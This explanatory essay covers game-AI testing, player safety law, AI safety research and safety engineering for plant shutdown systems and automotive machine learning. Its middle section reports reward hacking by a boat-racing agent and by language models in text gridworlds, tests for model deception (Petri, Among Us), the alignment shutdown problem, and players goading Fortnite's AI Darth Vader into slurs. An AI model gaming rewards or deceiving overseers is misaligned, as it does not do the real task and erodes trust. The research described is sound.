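In *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026), Fuchs, Gosselin-Grant and colleagues looked for weaknesses in the goalie of EA's ice hockey game NHL 26 by training a computer-controlled forward to score. In twenty separate runs, the forward kept settling on one of the same two shots. They then trained a series of forwards, each with no reward for repeating an earlier forward's type of shot from within two metres of the same spot. Six of the resulting tricks matched exploits that playtesters had found in sessions lasting hours. The experiment used an outdated version of the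 game in which those exploits still worked, so it shows that the method can match human testers but not that it can find exploits they miss.

*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (Maniar and Banatt, 2026) describes tests at Riot Games in which language models played an unpublished role-playing game. The models often got stuck because of faulty navigation maps. If a model can find another way round, it reports the bug and carries on. A quest that nobody can finish is more serious, because it stops the game. After a successful run, a coding model can turn the playthrough into a script that repeats it on later versions without a language model. One such script finished the whole game in 7.6 minutes.

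Maniar and Banatt also planted one defect in each of 48 quests. The two best models each found 31. False alarms were rare. One of these models made 67 reports, and another language model with access to the answer key and the source code confirmed 66 of them and could not settle the other. Missing 17 of the 48 defects would be alarming in a machine that protects lives, but a games studio can also use human testers and later patch any defects that both the model and the testers miss.

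### Where players can come to harm

The most serious danger to players usually comes from other people. Adults can use a game's chat to groom children, winning their trust in order to abuse them. By June 2026 Roblox faced more than 150 child-safety lawsuits in a consolidated federal case, and others in state courts, according to Claims Journal's *Roblox Wants Deluge of Child Sex Abuse Cases Moved Out of Court* (2026). The lawsuits contain allegations, and their number does not measure how common grooming is on the platform.

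Automated moderation is supposed to catch such behaviour, but it can also punish innocent players. Suppose 1,000 of every million messages are abusive, and a filter catches 95 per cent of them while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It will flag 950 abusive messages and 9,990 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flagged messages are harmless. If the filter suspends accounts automatically, most of the people it suspends will have done nothing wrong. A higher threshold for flagging would spare many of them but let more abuse through. Grooming is even harder to detect, because questions such as "how old are you?" and "do you have your own phone?" are ordinary on their own and become worrying only in the context of a longer conversation.

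Age checks have similar problems. Roblox has agreed to check users' ages before they can chat, and one of its methods estimates age from a picture of the user's face. An error of two years could make a seventeen-year-old pass for an adult, or a nineteen-year-old for a child. Children can also get round the check, and Biometric Update's *Roblox on the hook for $12.5M in Nevada online child safety settlement* reports that Roblox is concerned that some parents help them.

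Children can also spend their parents' money. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, of using confusing buttons that led players into unwanted purchases and of letting children buy things without a parent's consent. Epic agreed to pay $245 million in refunds. The fault was in the shop's design and did not depend on AI, so a team that looked only at the game's AI would have missed it.

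### Darth Vader learns to swear

On 16 May 2025, Epic added a Darth Vader to Fortnite who could hold a conversation. He spoke in an AI version of the voice of the late James Earl Jones, who played him. The Walt Disney Company said Epic had consulted Jones's family closely. Epic used Google's Gemini models and the voice company ElevenLabs, according to GamesRadar+'s *Fortnite adds a generative AI Darth Vader*.

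Epic had set the character up to refuse flirtation. EpicFlix's *AI-Powered Darth Vader in Fortnite Sparks Controversy with Inappropriate Responses* reports that children under 13 needed a parent's permission to talk to him, and that players could report what he said. Even so, players got him to swear almost immediately. Game File's *AI Darth Vader curses in Fortnite, prompting Epic to rush some clean-up* describes how one player swore at him and he swore back. In another clip, he appeared to use an anti-gay slur.

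Epic said it sent out a fix for the swearing within 30 minutes. On the same day it corrected a reply to a player's prompt about "carcinogens", according to PinkNews' *Fortnite issues fix after players make AI-powered Darth Vader use homophobic slurs* (2025). Neither statement explained what Epic had changed. It may have altered the model's instructions or blocked certain words in its output. A second correction so soon suggests that Epic was fixing replies one at a time. Epic's assurance that the swearing should not happen again was the only public evidence that the swearing fix worked.

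A tester can listen to all of the guard's recorded lines before release. Nobody could do that with Vader, because the model composes each reply to suit what a player has just said. Testers can only sample his replies, preferably by trying to provoke bad ones, as people who red-team general-purpose chatbots do. The children's privacy measures also make incidents harder to investigate. Epic said that it reviewed Vader's replies but did not store players' voices or transcripts of them. A report would therefore contain his half of the conversation without the words that provoked it, although the clips that players posted online contained both.

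### Who has the legal duties?

Few of these duties apply to a game that one person plays offline and that collects no data. They start to apply when the company collects information about children, lets players talk to each other or sells things to players. The company that runs the service is responsible for meeting them, rather than its engineers.

In the United States, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act applies to online services aimed at children under 13, and to others that know they have users of that age. Their operators must get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting a child's personal information, which can include voice recordings. The FTC enforces the law. In the 2022 case, Epic also agreed to pay $275 million over children's privacy and to turn off voice and text chat by default for children and teenagers.

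Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 covers services where users can encounter what other users post or say. The provider must assess the risk of illegal content and, if children are likely to use the service, the risk of harm to them, then take proportionate steps to reduce these risks. The regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. As passed, the Act fits player chat better than a character like Vader, whose words come from the company's own software.

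The European Union's Digital Services Act covers mistakes in moderation as well as harmful content. A platform must generally give users a reason when it removes their posts or suspends their accounts. Larger platforms must also let users complain, and they may not leave the decision on a complaint entirely to software. An engineer who builds an automated filter for Europe therefore needs to make it record why it acted and build a way for complaints to reach a human reviewer.

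American states have obtained rules for Roblox through settlements. Roblox agreed to pay Nevada $12.5 million, Alabama $12.2 million and West Virginia about $11 million. Biometric Update's *Roblox settles with Alabama, West Virginia* reports that the West Virginia terms allow adults to contact users under 16 only as verified trusted contacts. KSL's *Roblox to pay Kansas AG's office $10M* reports that Kansas obtained $10 million and limits on transfers of Robux, the platform's currency. In Nevada, Roblox must leave messages involving minors unencrypted, which allows them to be checked for abuse but takes away some of the children's privacy.

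### The boat that did not finish the race

Games entered AI safety research by a separate route. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Its reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players.

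This was a clear case of reward hacking, but such behavior is hard to study in a commercial game because so much happens at once. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), a DeepMind paper, introduced much simpler games on grids of at most ten squares by ten. In each game, the agent receives a visible reward, while a hidden score measures what the researchers actually want.

The version of the boat race in "AI Safety Gridworlds" shows how an agent's reward can differ from its hidden score. The agent loses 1 point on every step and earns 3 for entering an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. A boat that sails round the track enters an arrow tile on every second step, but so does a boat that moves back and forth on and off a single arrow tile. Over 100 steps, each earns 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points. The hidden score measures progress round the track, so it is high for the first boat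 and close to zero for the second.

In games like this one, the two learning algorithms that Leike and colleagues tested became good at earning the visible reward but did badly on the hidden score. Leike and colleagues accept that the test can look unfair, since nothing tells the agent that laps matter, but they argue that designers of real systems will also leave things out of the reward.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the gridworlds into text and gave them to language models. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini moved back and forth between two squares, while a Qwen3 reasoning model completed laps. Çağatan and Zhao call the back-and-forth loop an exploit, but some of this failure looks like confusion. A model that exploited the loop competently would have earned about as much visible reward as one completing laps, but GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.43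 points, compared with 24.07 for the Qwen3 model. In another gridworld, the same Qwen3 model appeared to accept being switched off, but only because it had mistaken the switch-off square for something to collect.

### What replaced the gridworlds

Researchers now mostly want to test language models on tasks like the ones people give them. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) adapts the boat race to an office job in which a model handles support tickets and can improve its figures without solving anyone's problem. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) plants loopholes in text games so that a program can detect cheating, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same in 89 coding tasks. Planted loopholes make cheating easy to count, but a model might behave differently with unintentional ones.

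Anthropic tests its models in simulated conversations and tasks. In its Petri tool, one model acts out situations that might tempt the model under test to deceive or to help with something harmful, and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic has included Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Researchers also still use games. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski (2026) had language models play 1,100 rounds of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to avoid discovery. The impostors mostly equivocated rather than lying outright, and it rarely helped them win.

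None of this makes a game safer for its players, and the researchers did not intend it to. The NHL 26 forwards and the CoastRunners boat both scored in ways the designers had not wanted. EA was looking for faults in the goalie so that it could fix the game. OpenAI wanted to know why its training method had produced the boat's behavior, so it had no reason to fix CoastRunners. An engineer could be excellent at one of these jobs without ever having done the other.

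### What the engineer must know, what counts as evidence, and who checks

An engineer who programs guards and goalkeepers needs to know what players enjoy and how to use behaviour trees, planners and, increasingly, reinforcement learning. An engineer who protects players needs to understand classifiers and their error rates, how abusers approach children, and enough law to know what data the company may keep. Building a character like Vader requires some of both kinds of knowledge, because he is part of the game and also talks to children.

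Game companies judge ordinary game AI by whether testers can finish the game, whether known bugs are fixed and whether players find the characters believable. They judge player safety by how much abuse the filters miss, how often the filters penalize innocent players and how quickly staff deal with reports. Many of these figures come from the live service, so companies learn how well their protections work partly from what happens to children who already rely on them.

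The studio does most of the checking itself. Console makers test games for crashes and other technical faults before release, and rating bodies such as PEGI in Europe judge whether the content suits a given age. Neither can check what strangers will say in chat after release. Regulators and courts can investigate, but usually after something has gone wrong. They examine the company's conduct rather than the competence of its engineers, who need no credential to do this work.

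## What does a safety-critical shutdown system demand?

A shutdown system in a chemical plant may go unused for years, but it must work the first time it is needed. A games company can learn how well its filters perform from its live service, while a plant's owner needs good evidence that the shutdown system will work before anything goes wrong. Engineers follow two standards. IEC 61508, the general standard, is mainly for makers of safety equipment. IEC 61511 adapts it for those who design and run plants in the process industries, such as chemicals, oil and gas.

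Suppose a pipeline feeds flammable gas into a steel vessel that can safely hold 16 bar. A control system adjusts a valve on the feed to keep the pressure at 10 bar. If the pressure reaches 13 bar, a separate high-pressure trip should close another valve to cut off the feed. This trip is a safety function, and it takes a good deal of work to decide whether the plant needs it, how reliable it must be and whether it meets that requirement.

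### Finding the hazard

The work starts with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the plant's drawings one section at a time. The team usually includes a process designer, an instrument engineer and someone who will operate the plant. They combine guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" with quantities such as flow and pressure, and ask what could cause each combination and what would happen next.

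Many of the combinations are harmless, but "more pressure" in the vessel is dangerous. A faulty sensor could make the control system let in too much gas, or an operator could leave a bypass open after maintenance. The vessel would then burst unless something else stopped the rise in pressure. The team notes that the plant already has an alarm and a relief valve, which vents gas before the vessel reaches its limit. A HAZOP depends heavily on the team's experience, and it can easily miss an accident caused by two unrelated failures at once.

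In a layers-of-protection analysis (LOPA), an analyst assigns rough numbers to what the team has found. Suppose the faulty sensor and the open bypass each cause a dangerous rise in pressure once every ten years, for a total of 0.2 events a year. The relief valve fails one time in 100. The analyst doesn't count the alarm as protection because it uses the control system's sensor. A low reading from that sensor would both cause the rise in pressure and keep the alarm silent.

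Without the trip, the vessel would burst 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002 times a year, or once in 500 years. If the company will accept a burst only once in 100,000 years, the trip must cut the rate by a factor of 200. It may therefore fail no more than once in every 200 times it has to act, a probability of 0.005.

IEC 61508 grades safety functions that have to act no more than once a year by their average probability of failure on demand:

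| Safety integrity level | Average probability of failure on demand | Failures, at most |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 1 in 10 demands |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 1 in 100 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1 in 1,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 1 in 10,000 demands |

The trip needs SIL 2. Functions that act more often, such as a car's brakes, have different SIL bands, based on dangerous failures per hour. The result of a LOPA can look more exact than it is, because it depends on the company's choice to accept one burst in 100,000 years. A company that accepted one in 10,000 years would need only SIL 1.

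### Designing and testing the trip

The engineers now write down what the trip must do. If the pressure could climb from 13 to 16 bar in 40 seconds, the trip has to detect the problem and close the valve much faster than that. It has its own sensor, valve and small computer, called a logic solver, so that a fault in the control system cannot disable it. Compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, which closes it if the air or the electricity fails.

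Some failures are still dangerous, and nothing reveals them. A valve that has stood open for months can seize, for instance, and the plant will run normally until the day it needs to close. Suppose the sensor, logic solver and valve together suffer one hidden dangerous failure per million hours, or about one in 114 years. Staff test the trip once a year, which is every 8,760 hours. A failure is equally likely at any point in the year, so on average it stays hidden for half the year. The average probability of failure on demand is therefore:

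0.000001 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.0044

This is within SIL 2 and just meets the LOPA target of 0.005. NTNU's *Calculation of system reliability metrics* explains that the probability changes between tests and that engineers usually work with the average. Here the probability rises from almost zero just after a test to nearly 0.009 just before the next.

The result depends on people carrying out the tests on schedule. If the plant tested only every fifteen months, the average would rise to 0.0055 and the trip would miss its target. The test also has to cover the whole function. Closing the valve stops production, so a manager may be tempted to test only the sensor and the logic solver. Suppose the yearly test finds 70 per cent of hidden failures, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every ten years. The average becomes 0.7 × 0.0044 + 0.3 × 0.000001 × 87,600 / 2, or about 0.016, which drops the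 trip to SIL 1 even though the equipment is the same.

### Adding a second channel

The engineers could add a second channel, with another sensor, logic solver and valve, so that either channel can cut off the feed. Both channels would rarely be out of action together unless a single cause disabled both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, a technician may miscalibrate both sensors on the same morning, or the same dirt may clog both valves.

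Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, gives an approximation for two channels, where PFD is the probability of failure on demand for one channel and β is the share of failures that affect both:

4/3 × PFD² + β × PFD

The 4/3 is there because both channels are most likely to have failed towards the end of the year, so hidden failures overlap more often than the yearly averages suggest. With a common-cause share of 10 per cent, the calculation is:

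4/3 × 0.0044² + 0.1 × 0.0044 = 0.000026 + 0.00044 = 0.00046 (rounded)

The second channel makes the trip about nine times more reliable and brings it within SIL 3. Common causes account for about 94 per cent of the remaining failures. An engineer who forgot them would calculate a failure probability of 0.000026 and claim SIL 4. By this formula, a third identical channel would hardly help, because it would leave the 0.00044 from common causes unchanged. Halving the common-cause share would nearly halve the total, so it makes more sense to buy the valves from different makers or have different technicians calibrate the sensors.

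The 10 per cent therefore matters a great deal, and it is much harder to establish than the failure rate of a single valve. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) bases such shares on operating experience and provides checklists for particular types of equipment.

Before the plant starts up, someone who did not do the work has to check all of it. IEC 61511 requires a functional safety assessment by a team with at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. IEC 61508 calls for more independence at higher SILs, from an independent person at SIL 1 to an independent organisation at SIL 4. A good assessor might ask why the LOPA gave no credit for the alarm, or ask to see the record of the valve's closing time. The checks continue once the plant is running, since a new valve or a higher feed rate can undermine the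 original calculation.

### Why the calculation leaves out software

These numbers apply to random hardware faults, such as corrosion or a burnt-out component. Nobody can predict when a particular sensor will fail, but records of thousands of sensors give a rate. A software design mistake, by contrast, can cause the same failure every time. Suppose the program trips at a reading of 1,300 because the programmer expected kilopascals, but the sensors report in bar. At 13 bar, the program compares 13 with 1,300 and leaves the valve open, and this happens in both channels if they run the same program.

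A proof test would soon expose that mistake. A subtler mistake might appear only when two readings change within the same fraction of a second, which may never happen in a test. Kurt Asmis, who was responsible for accepting safety-critical software at Canada's nuclear regulator, explains in *Inspection of Safety Critical Software* why his staff could not simply apply their experience with hardware to software. If a containment building holds at 1.15 times its design pressure, they can reasonably expect it to hold at every lower pressure. But software can give the right answer for two nearly identical inputs and the wrong one for an input between them.

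Other familiar remedies are also weaker. Separate teams can write different programs for the same task, but Asmis notes that the teams tend to make related mistakes. Extra error checks make the program more complicated and so harder to analyse.

For software, IEC 61508 therefore requires stricter development methods at higher safety integrity levels rather than a failure rate. These methods should lead to better software, but nobody can show that a given set of them produces a program that fails on fewer than 0.5% of demands. Very low failure rates are also hard to measure directly because of the limits of testing.

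### The shutdown software at Darlington

Canada's regulator faced this problem at the Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto. Each of its four reactors has two independent shutdown systems. One drops rods that absorb neutrons into the core, and the other injects a liquid that does the same. Each system has three channels and acts when two of them signal a shutdown. Each system could be unavailable for no more than a thousandth of the time, or about nine hours a year. The designers used different computers and programming languages for the two systems to guard against common-cause failures.

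They had also implemented the shutdown decision entirely in software, for the first time in Canada. Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston (1993), in *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods*, interviewed people on both sides of the dispute that followed. Ontario Hydro, which owned the station, and Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), which designed the systems, expected software to be cheaper and easier to change, and predicted a saving of C$1 million.

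In 1982 the regulator, then called the Atomic Energy Control Board, had no objection in principle to the new systems, as long as they were as simple as the old ones. In a 1985 audit, it found that staff had not always followed their development plan and had started coding before issuing the specification. In a 1987 audit, it could not tell whether the software met its requirements. It hired David Parnas, a computer scientist then at Queen's University in Ontario.

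Parnas concluded that the software was not good enough for a safety-critical task, and that the documents were too poor for anyone to review it properly. He wanted Ontario Hydro to restructure the code using information hiding, in which each part of a program conceals one design decision so that changing the decision later affects only that part. Ontario Hydro refused. Its engineers argued that the code had a good record, that nobody had found a safety problem in it, and that a rewrite could introduce new errors. They also hired Nancy Leveson, who later studied the Therac-25 accidents. A fault tree analysis of the code found no error that could lead to a hazard, but it prompted 42 changes.

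By January 1989 the two sides were at an impasse. Parnas proposed checking the existing code mathematically. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, describe how it worked:

1. AECL and Ontario Hydro wrote a precise description of what each shutdown system should do, in the form of tables.
2. A team of analysts worked backwards from the code. For each subprogram they made a table that showed how its outputs depended on its inputs, leaving out the steps in between.
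3. Another team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every mathematical difference to see whether it affected the system's behaviour.
4. The companies presented the results to the regulator at a meeting with an independent moderator.

For the high-pressure trip in the chemical plant, a table of requirements might look like this:

| Pressure reading | Trip signal |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5 bar | Off |
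| From 12.5 bar to just below 13 bar | Same as a moment ago |
| 13 bar or more | On |

The middle row stops the signal from flickering when the pressure hovers around 13 bar. Lawford and Wassyng (2012) write in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems* that the rows of such a table must not overlap and must together cover every possible input. If the table made from the code had "above 13 bar" in the last row, the comparison would show a difference at exactly 13 bar, a value that a tester might never try.

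### What the checking cost and what it found

Analysts did nearly all of this by hand, using Microsoft Excel to draw up the tables. Up to 30 people worked on it at one time. One contractor, Alan Wassyng, came for six weeks and stayed for nearly ten months. The specifications, code and proofs filled 25 thick binders for each system. The programs were fairly small. Ontario Hydro and the regulator later counted about 2,500 executable lines in the system that drops the rods.

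Accounts of the cost differ widely. Craigen and colleagues estimate that the shutdown computers cost about C$16 million, a quarter of which went to verification, and that the mathematical review took 35 person-years. Bill Kelly, who worked on the verification, claims in *Parnas Tables* that the verification cost more than $18 million, and that Ontario Hydro spent more than $30 million with no increase in safety. His calculation for the $18 million, 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, appears to represent 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at $100 an hour. That is well over twice the effort that Craigen and colleagues report, so the estimates probably cover different work.

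The delay may have cost more than the checking. Craigen and colleagues put the delay at two or three months at least, and perhaps as much as a year, while Ontario Hydro paid C$20 million a month in interest. The software may not have caused all of it, since Parnas pointed out that the station also had trouble with vibration and bearings.

Kelly's view that safety did not improve is hard to accept in full. According to Parnas, the review uncovered a major error, caused by an ambiguity in the documents, that earlier tests and reviews had missed. Ontario Hydro's engineers maintained that nobody had found a safety-related problem, but Craigen and colleagues concluded that the companies did change the code in a few cases where safety was at issue. Kelly's technical criticism is stronger. He points out that the proofs ignored issues such as timing and the compiler, which translates the program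 into machine instructions. Lawford and Wassyng likewise insist that proofs do not replace testing, which examines the system itself rather than a model of it.

### A licence with a condition

The regulator allowed Darlington to run at full power in February 1990, but wrote that the software was acceptable for the present and unsuitable in the longer term. Ontario Hydro had to agree on a proper standard and then redesign the software. It had chosen software partly for its flexibility, but until the redesign it could not change the shutdown systems, because even a small change might have meant repeating the whole verification.

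Ontario Hydro and AECL wrote the standard first. It required mathematical descriptions of what the software should do. In the redesign, the programmers used information hiding, as Parnas had wanted. Engineers checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, which split one huge comparison into smaller ones. Lawford and Wassyng report that a proof-checking program verified about 70 per cent of more than 200 blocks of the design. The engineers used careful manual arguments for the rest. They could rerun the automatic proofs overnight after any change, but they also had to repeat them by hand because an undetected fault in the tool could have hidden one in the software.

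The regulator agreed on the process in advance, then examined a sample of the finished work in detail rather than checking everything again. The developers could not know which parts it would choose, so they had reason to do all of the work well. Wassyng and colleagues consider the new approach a success, although Wassyng worked on the original verification and is not a neutral judge. The improvement they describe is at least plausible, because engineers who know how others will check a program can make it easier to check.

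### Where AI can enter

In *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, Mariani (2023) found limited guidance on how to specify, design and verify AI for functions that affect safety. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469), published in January 2024, covers three ways of using AI. In the chemical plant, a neural network could decide when to close the valve, which would make AI part of the safety function. AI could also adjust the feed to get more product from the vessel, while a conventional trip protected the vessel from the AI's mistakes. Or engineers could use AI to draft the trip's program, then check the draft before installing it.

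TR 5469 is a technical report, so it describes methods and risks without setting requirements. ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification with the same title, TS 22440. They intend it as a comprehensive guide for professionals who develop safety-related systems, and it covers the same three uses. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026.

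The general standard, IEC 61508, is also being revised. The current edition dates from 2010 and advises against most use of AI to correct faults. IEC lists a clarification about AI among the changes to the scope of the third edition. The final text of the software part, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, had reached the formal approval stage by 1 June 2026.

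*Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC), warns that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component. It does not ban AI from safety functions, but it recommends the simplest technology that will do the job and suggests that conventional systems could limit what an AI component can do. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance. NRC's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records that companies asked the regulator to consider regulatory "sandboxes", where both sides could work out how to use AI in safety-related applications.

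Regulators of chemical plants tend to let companies choose their technology. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, expects employers to assess and control the risks of AI under the same general duties that apply to other equipment. A company that used a neural network to control the shutdown would therefore have to justify that choice with little precedent.

### Why designers usually keep AI out of the trip

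A pressure trip compares one number with another, and a neural network would do this no better. Engineers would also lose their usual evidence, because they could not put a credible failure probability into the calculation or check the network as the analysts checked the code at Darlington. That method requires writing down the correct output for every input. Engineers can do this for a pressure reading, but nobody has a complete table of what a network should conclude from every possible camera image. Retraining the network would also change its behaviour, so engineers would have to repeat much of the checking.

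An engineer who works only on AI outside the trip can still make a plant less safe. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a power station's turbine. The turbine might then stop unexpectedly more often, causing more reactor shutdowns and more demands on the safety systems. The same could happen in the chemical plant. If an AI controller lost control of the pressure once a year instead of once in five years, the trip could be allowed to fail on no more than 0.001 of demands. A single channel, which fails on 0.0044 of demands, would no longer be good enough.

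The case for AI is stronger where no simple instrument can detect the danger. A camera with a neural network might spot a person inside a machine's working area, or see smoke before it reaches a detector. In the chemical plant, a network might recognise the early signs of a runaway reaction before the pressure rises. One cautious design lets the network close the valve but not prevent the conventional trip from closing it. If the network misses the danger, the plant still has its original protection. False alarms would still be a problem, since shutdowns are expensive and restarting a plant has its own hazards.

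This separation also makes the trip a simpler problem than the "shutdown problem" in alignment research, where the system people want to switch off may have reasons to prevent the shutdown.

### What the engineer must know, what counts as evidence, and who checks

The engineer has to know the process well enough to see how it could go wrong, which in a chemical plant means some chemistry and a good understanding of valves and sensors. The engineer also needs to know HAZOP, LOPA, reliability calculations and the relevant standards. Software requires skill in writing precise requirements and checking programs against them. At Darlington, people with limited training in software engineering developed the first two versions of the code, and the software specialists who joined them did not always have a background in nuclear engineering. An engineer who wants to use AI near a safety function also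 needs to understand machine learning well enough to judge how a model could cause the surrounding equipment or operators to act wrongly.

The evidence for a shutdown system is a set of documents that link each hazard to the function that controls it, and that function to its design and test records. For hardware, the evidence includes failure rates and a calculated probability of failure on demand. For software, it is mostly precise requirements, reviews, tests and sometimes proofs. An accident-free record is welcome but cannot replace this evidence, because a shutdown system that has rarely had to act has had few chances to fail.

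Someone outside the design team checks the work before the plant starts up, and certification bodies often assess the equipment separately. Personal certificates in functional safety are common, though the standards require competence rather than any particular certificate. In the nuclear industry a regulator must also grant a licence, and at Darlington the regulator delayed a finished power station until it was satisfied. Chemical plant inspectors rarely examine a single trip in such detail. They usually check whether the company has a sound system for managing its hazards, and the company remains responsible for showing that the valve will close.

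## What is required when AI is part of a car, an aircraft or a medical device?

Designers can usually keep AI out of a plant's shutdown system, but carmakers have less choice when a car has to brake for pedestrians. No simple instrument can tell a person from a traffic cone, so the car relies on a neural network trained on images. Aircraft makers face a similar problem when they use cameras to find a runway, as do medical device companies when they use software to detect a stroke in a brain scan.

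SMIRK, described in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), is an emergency braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. It is a good example to study because its developers published its code, its data and their full safety argument. A radar looks for any object that the car would hit in less than four seconds. At 70 km/h, the highest speed SMIRK is designed for, the car covers about 78 metres in that time. A neural network then searches the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a "safety cage" checks whether the image resembles the training data and whether the detection is physically plausible, which rules out a pedestrian in mid-air. If the detection passes both checks, the car brakes as hard as it can.

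### When nothing has failed

ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions. For example, a loose connector could blank SMIRK's camera, or a memory error could block the command to brake. Engineers identify such faults, rate the danger and add protection, such as a self-test that warns the driver when the camera stops working.

But suppose someone is sitting in the road and the network does not recognise them as a person. The camera, the computer and the code all work as designed, and the car still hits the pedestrian. ISO 21448, which became a full standard in 2022, deals with this kind of hazard. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger it, such as low sun or an unusual posture, then change the function or show that the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for dangerous situations nobody has thought of, and have to estimate how likely the car is to meet one they have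 not found. The standard covers foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks.

Engineers can reduce such hazards by restricting the conditions in which the system may operate, called its operational design domain. SMIRK's domain is limited to rural roads in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line. The requirements also cover only upright pedestrians. These limits made a complete safety case possible, but a carmaker could not guarantee that its cars would never encounter someone who has fallen over on the road.

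ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the AI model itself. It gives guidance on setting the model's safety requirements, choosing and checking its data, testing it, and monitoring it in use. In the example of the person sitting in the road, an engineer using ISO 21448 would identify posture as a possible trigger, and one using ISO/PAS 8800 would then check whether the training images included enough seated people. "PAS" stands for publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard.

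### From a hazard to a set of images

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, divides this work into six stages. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) combines the process with templates for the argument that the component is safe. The method applies to offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples and stops learning before anyone uses it. Borg and colleagues produced 34 items of evidence when they applied it to SMIRK.

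The first stage determines which of the system's safety requirements the learned component must meet. A workshop identified two hazards. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, who could die, although the driver can still brake. The second is that it brakes for no reason, which engineers call ghost braking. This could also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it.

In the second stage, the team set numerical requirements based on these hazards. The network may miss at most 7 per cent of pedestrians within 50 metres and make at most one false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres. It processes ten images a second, and in 99 per cent of five-image sequences it must not miss a pedestrian in more than one image.

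The rule about sequences is the hardest to meet. Suppose the network misses 7 per cent of images and each miss is independent of the others. The chance of at most one miss in five images is:

0.93⁵ + 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ = 0.70 + 0.26 = 0.96

About 4 per cent of sequences would break the rule, four times as many as it allows. To comply, the network could miss no more than about 3 per cent of images. In practice, misses are likely to come in runs, because one image looks much like the next. In the extreme case, a network that missed 7 per cent of images would detect nothing in 7 per cent of sequences. A car at 70 km/h travels nearly 10 metres in the half second that a sequence lasts.

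A plant engineer would also ask where the 7 per cent came from. For the pressure trip, the permitted failure rate followed from how often the company would accept a burst vessel. Borg and colleagues took their main accuracy target, 93 per cent, from an example in the AMLAS guidance rather than from a tolerable number of deaths, then confirmed in the simulator that it was suitable for SMIRK.

In the third stage, which concerns data, the team wrote twenty requirements to make the images relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. One requires the box marking each pedestrian to contain the whole person and be no more than 10 per cent too large. Scripts then generated 4,928 scenes by combining eight human figures with 616 combinations of speed, direction and position. Another 100 scenes showed simple shapes such as cones, for which the car should not brake.

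The team kept some of the simulated people out of the training data so that the network could not pass its final test by memorizing them. The network trained on three adults, and the only child appeared in the final test. This makes the test more informative, but a carmaker would be unwise to train a real detector on data without children. The simulator also had no girls or female road workers, so the team could not include them however carefully it wrote its requirements.

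### Training and testing the detector

In the fourth stage the team trained the network and set its confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian at 0.448, to keep within the limit on false detections. A higher threshold would cause less ghost braking, but the network would miss more people. The safety cage involves a similar trade-off. Once it rejects an object as unfamiliar, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. If an odd shadow made a real pedestrian look unfamiliar for a moment, SMIRK would not brake for that person.

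In the fifth stage, engineers from a company that had not developed the network tested it on images the developers had not used. They measured its performance separately for groups such as children, people running and people far from the car, because a good average can hide a bad result for one group.

Even with the right images, the scores need careful interpretation. The test compares the network's box around a pedestrian with the true box by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Suppose the true box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the network's box covers only the top 45 rows. The shared area is 1,800 pixels and the total is 4,000, which gives a score of 0.45. The test counts this as a false detection because the score is below the required 0.5, even though the network has found a real person and braking would be correct.

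The sixth stage therefore tests the whole braking system. The team chose 25 of the 2,430 possible combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and angle, intending to include every pair of conditions at least once. They added 13 scenarios with simple shapes and planned to repeat each scenario with small random changes.

The 25 scenarios cannot cover every pair, although Borg and colleagues claim they do. Six types of pedestrian and five walking directions alone make 30 pairs, and each scenario can include only one of them. Only one scenario in their list has a pedestrian walking straight towards the car, and that pedestrian is a woman in business clothes, so no scenario has a child doing this. An independent assessor could find this gap with a few minutes' arithmetic, and that is a good reason to have an assessor.

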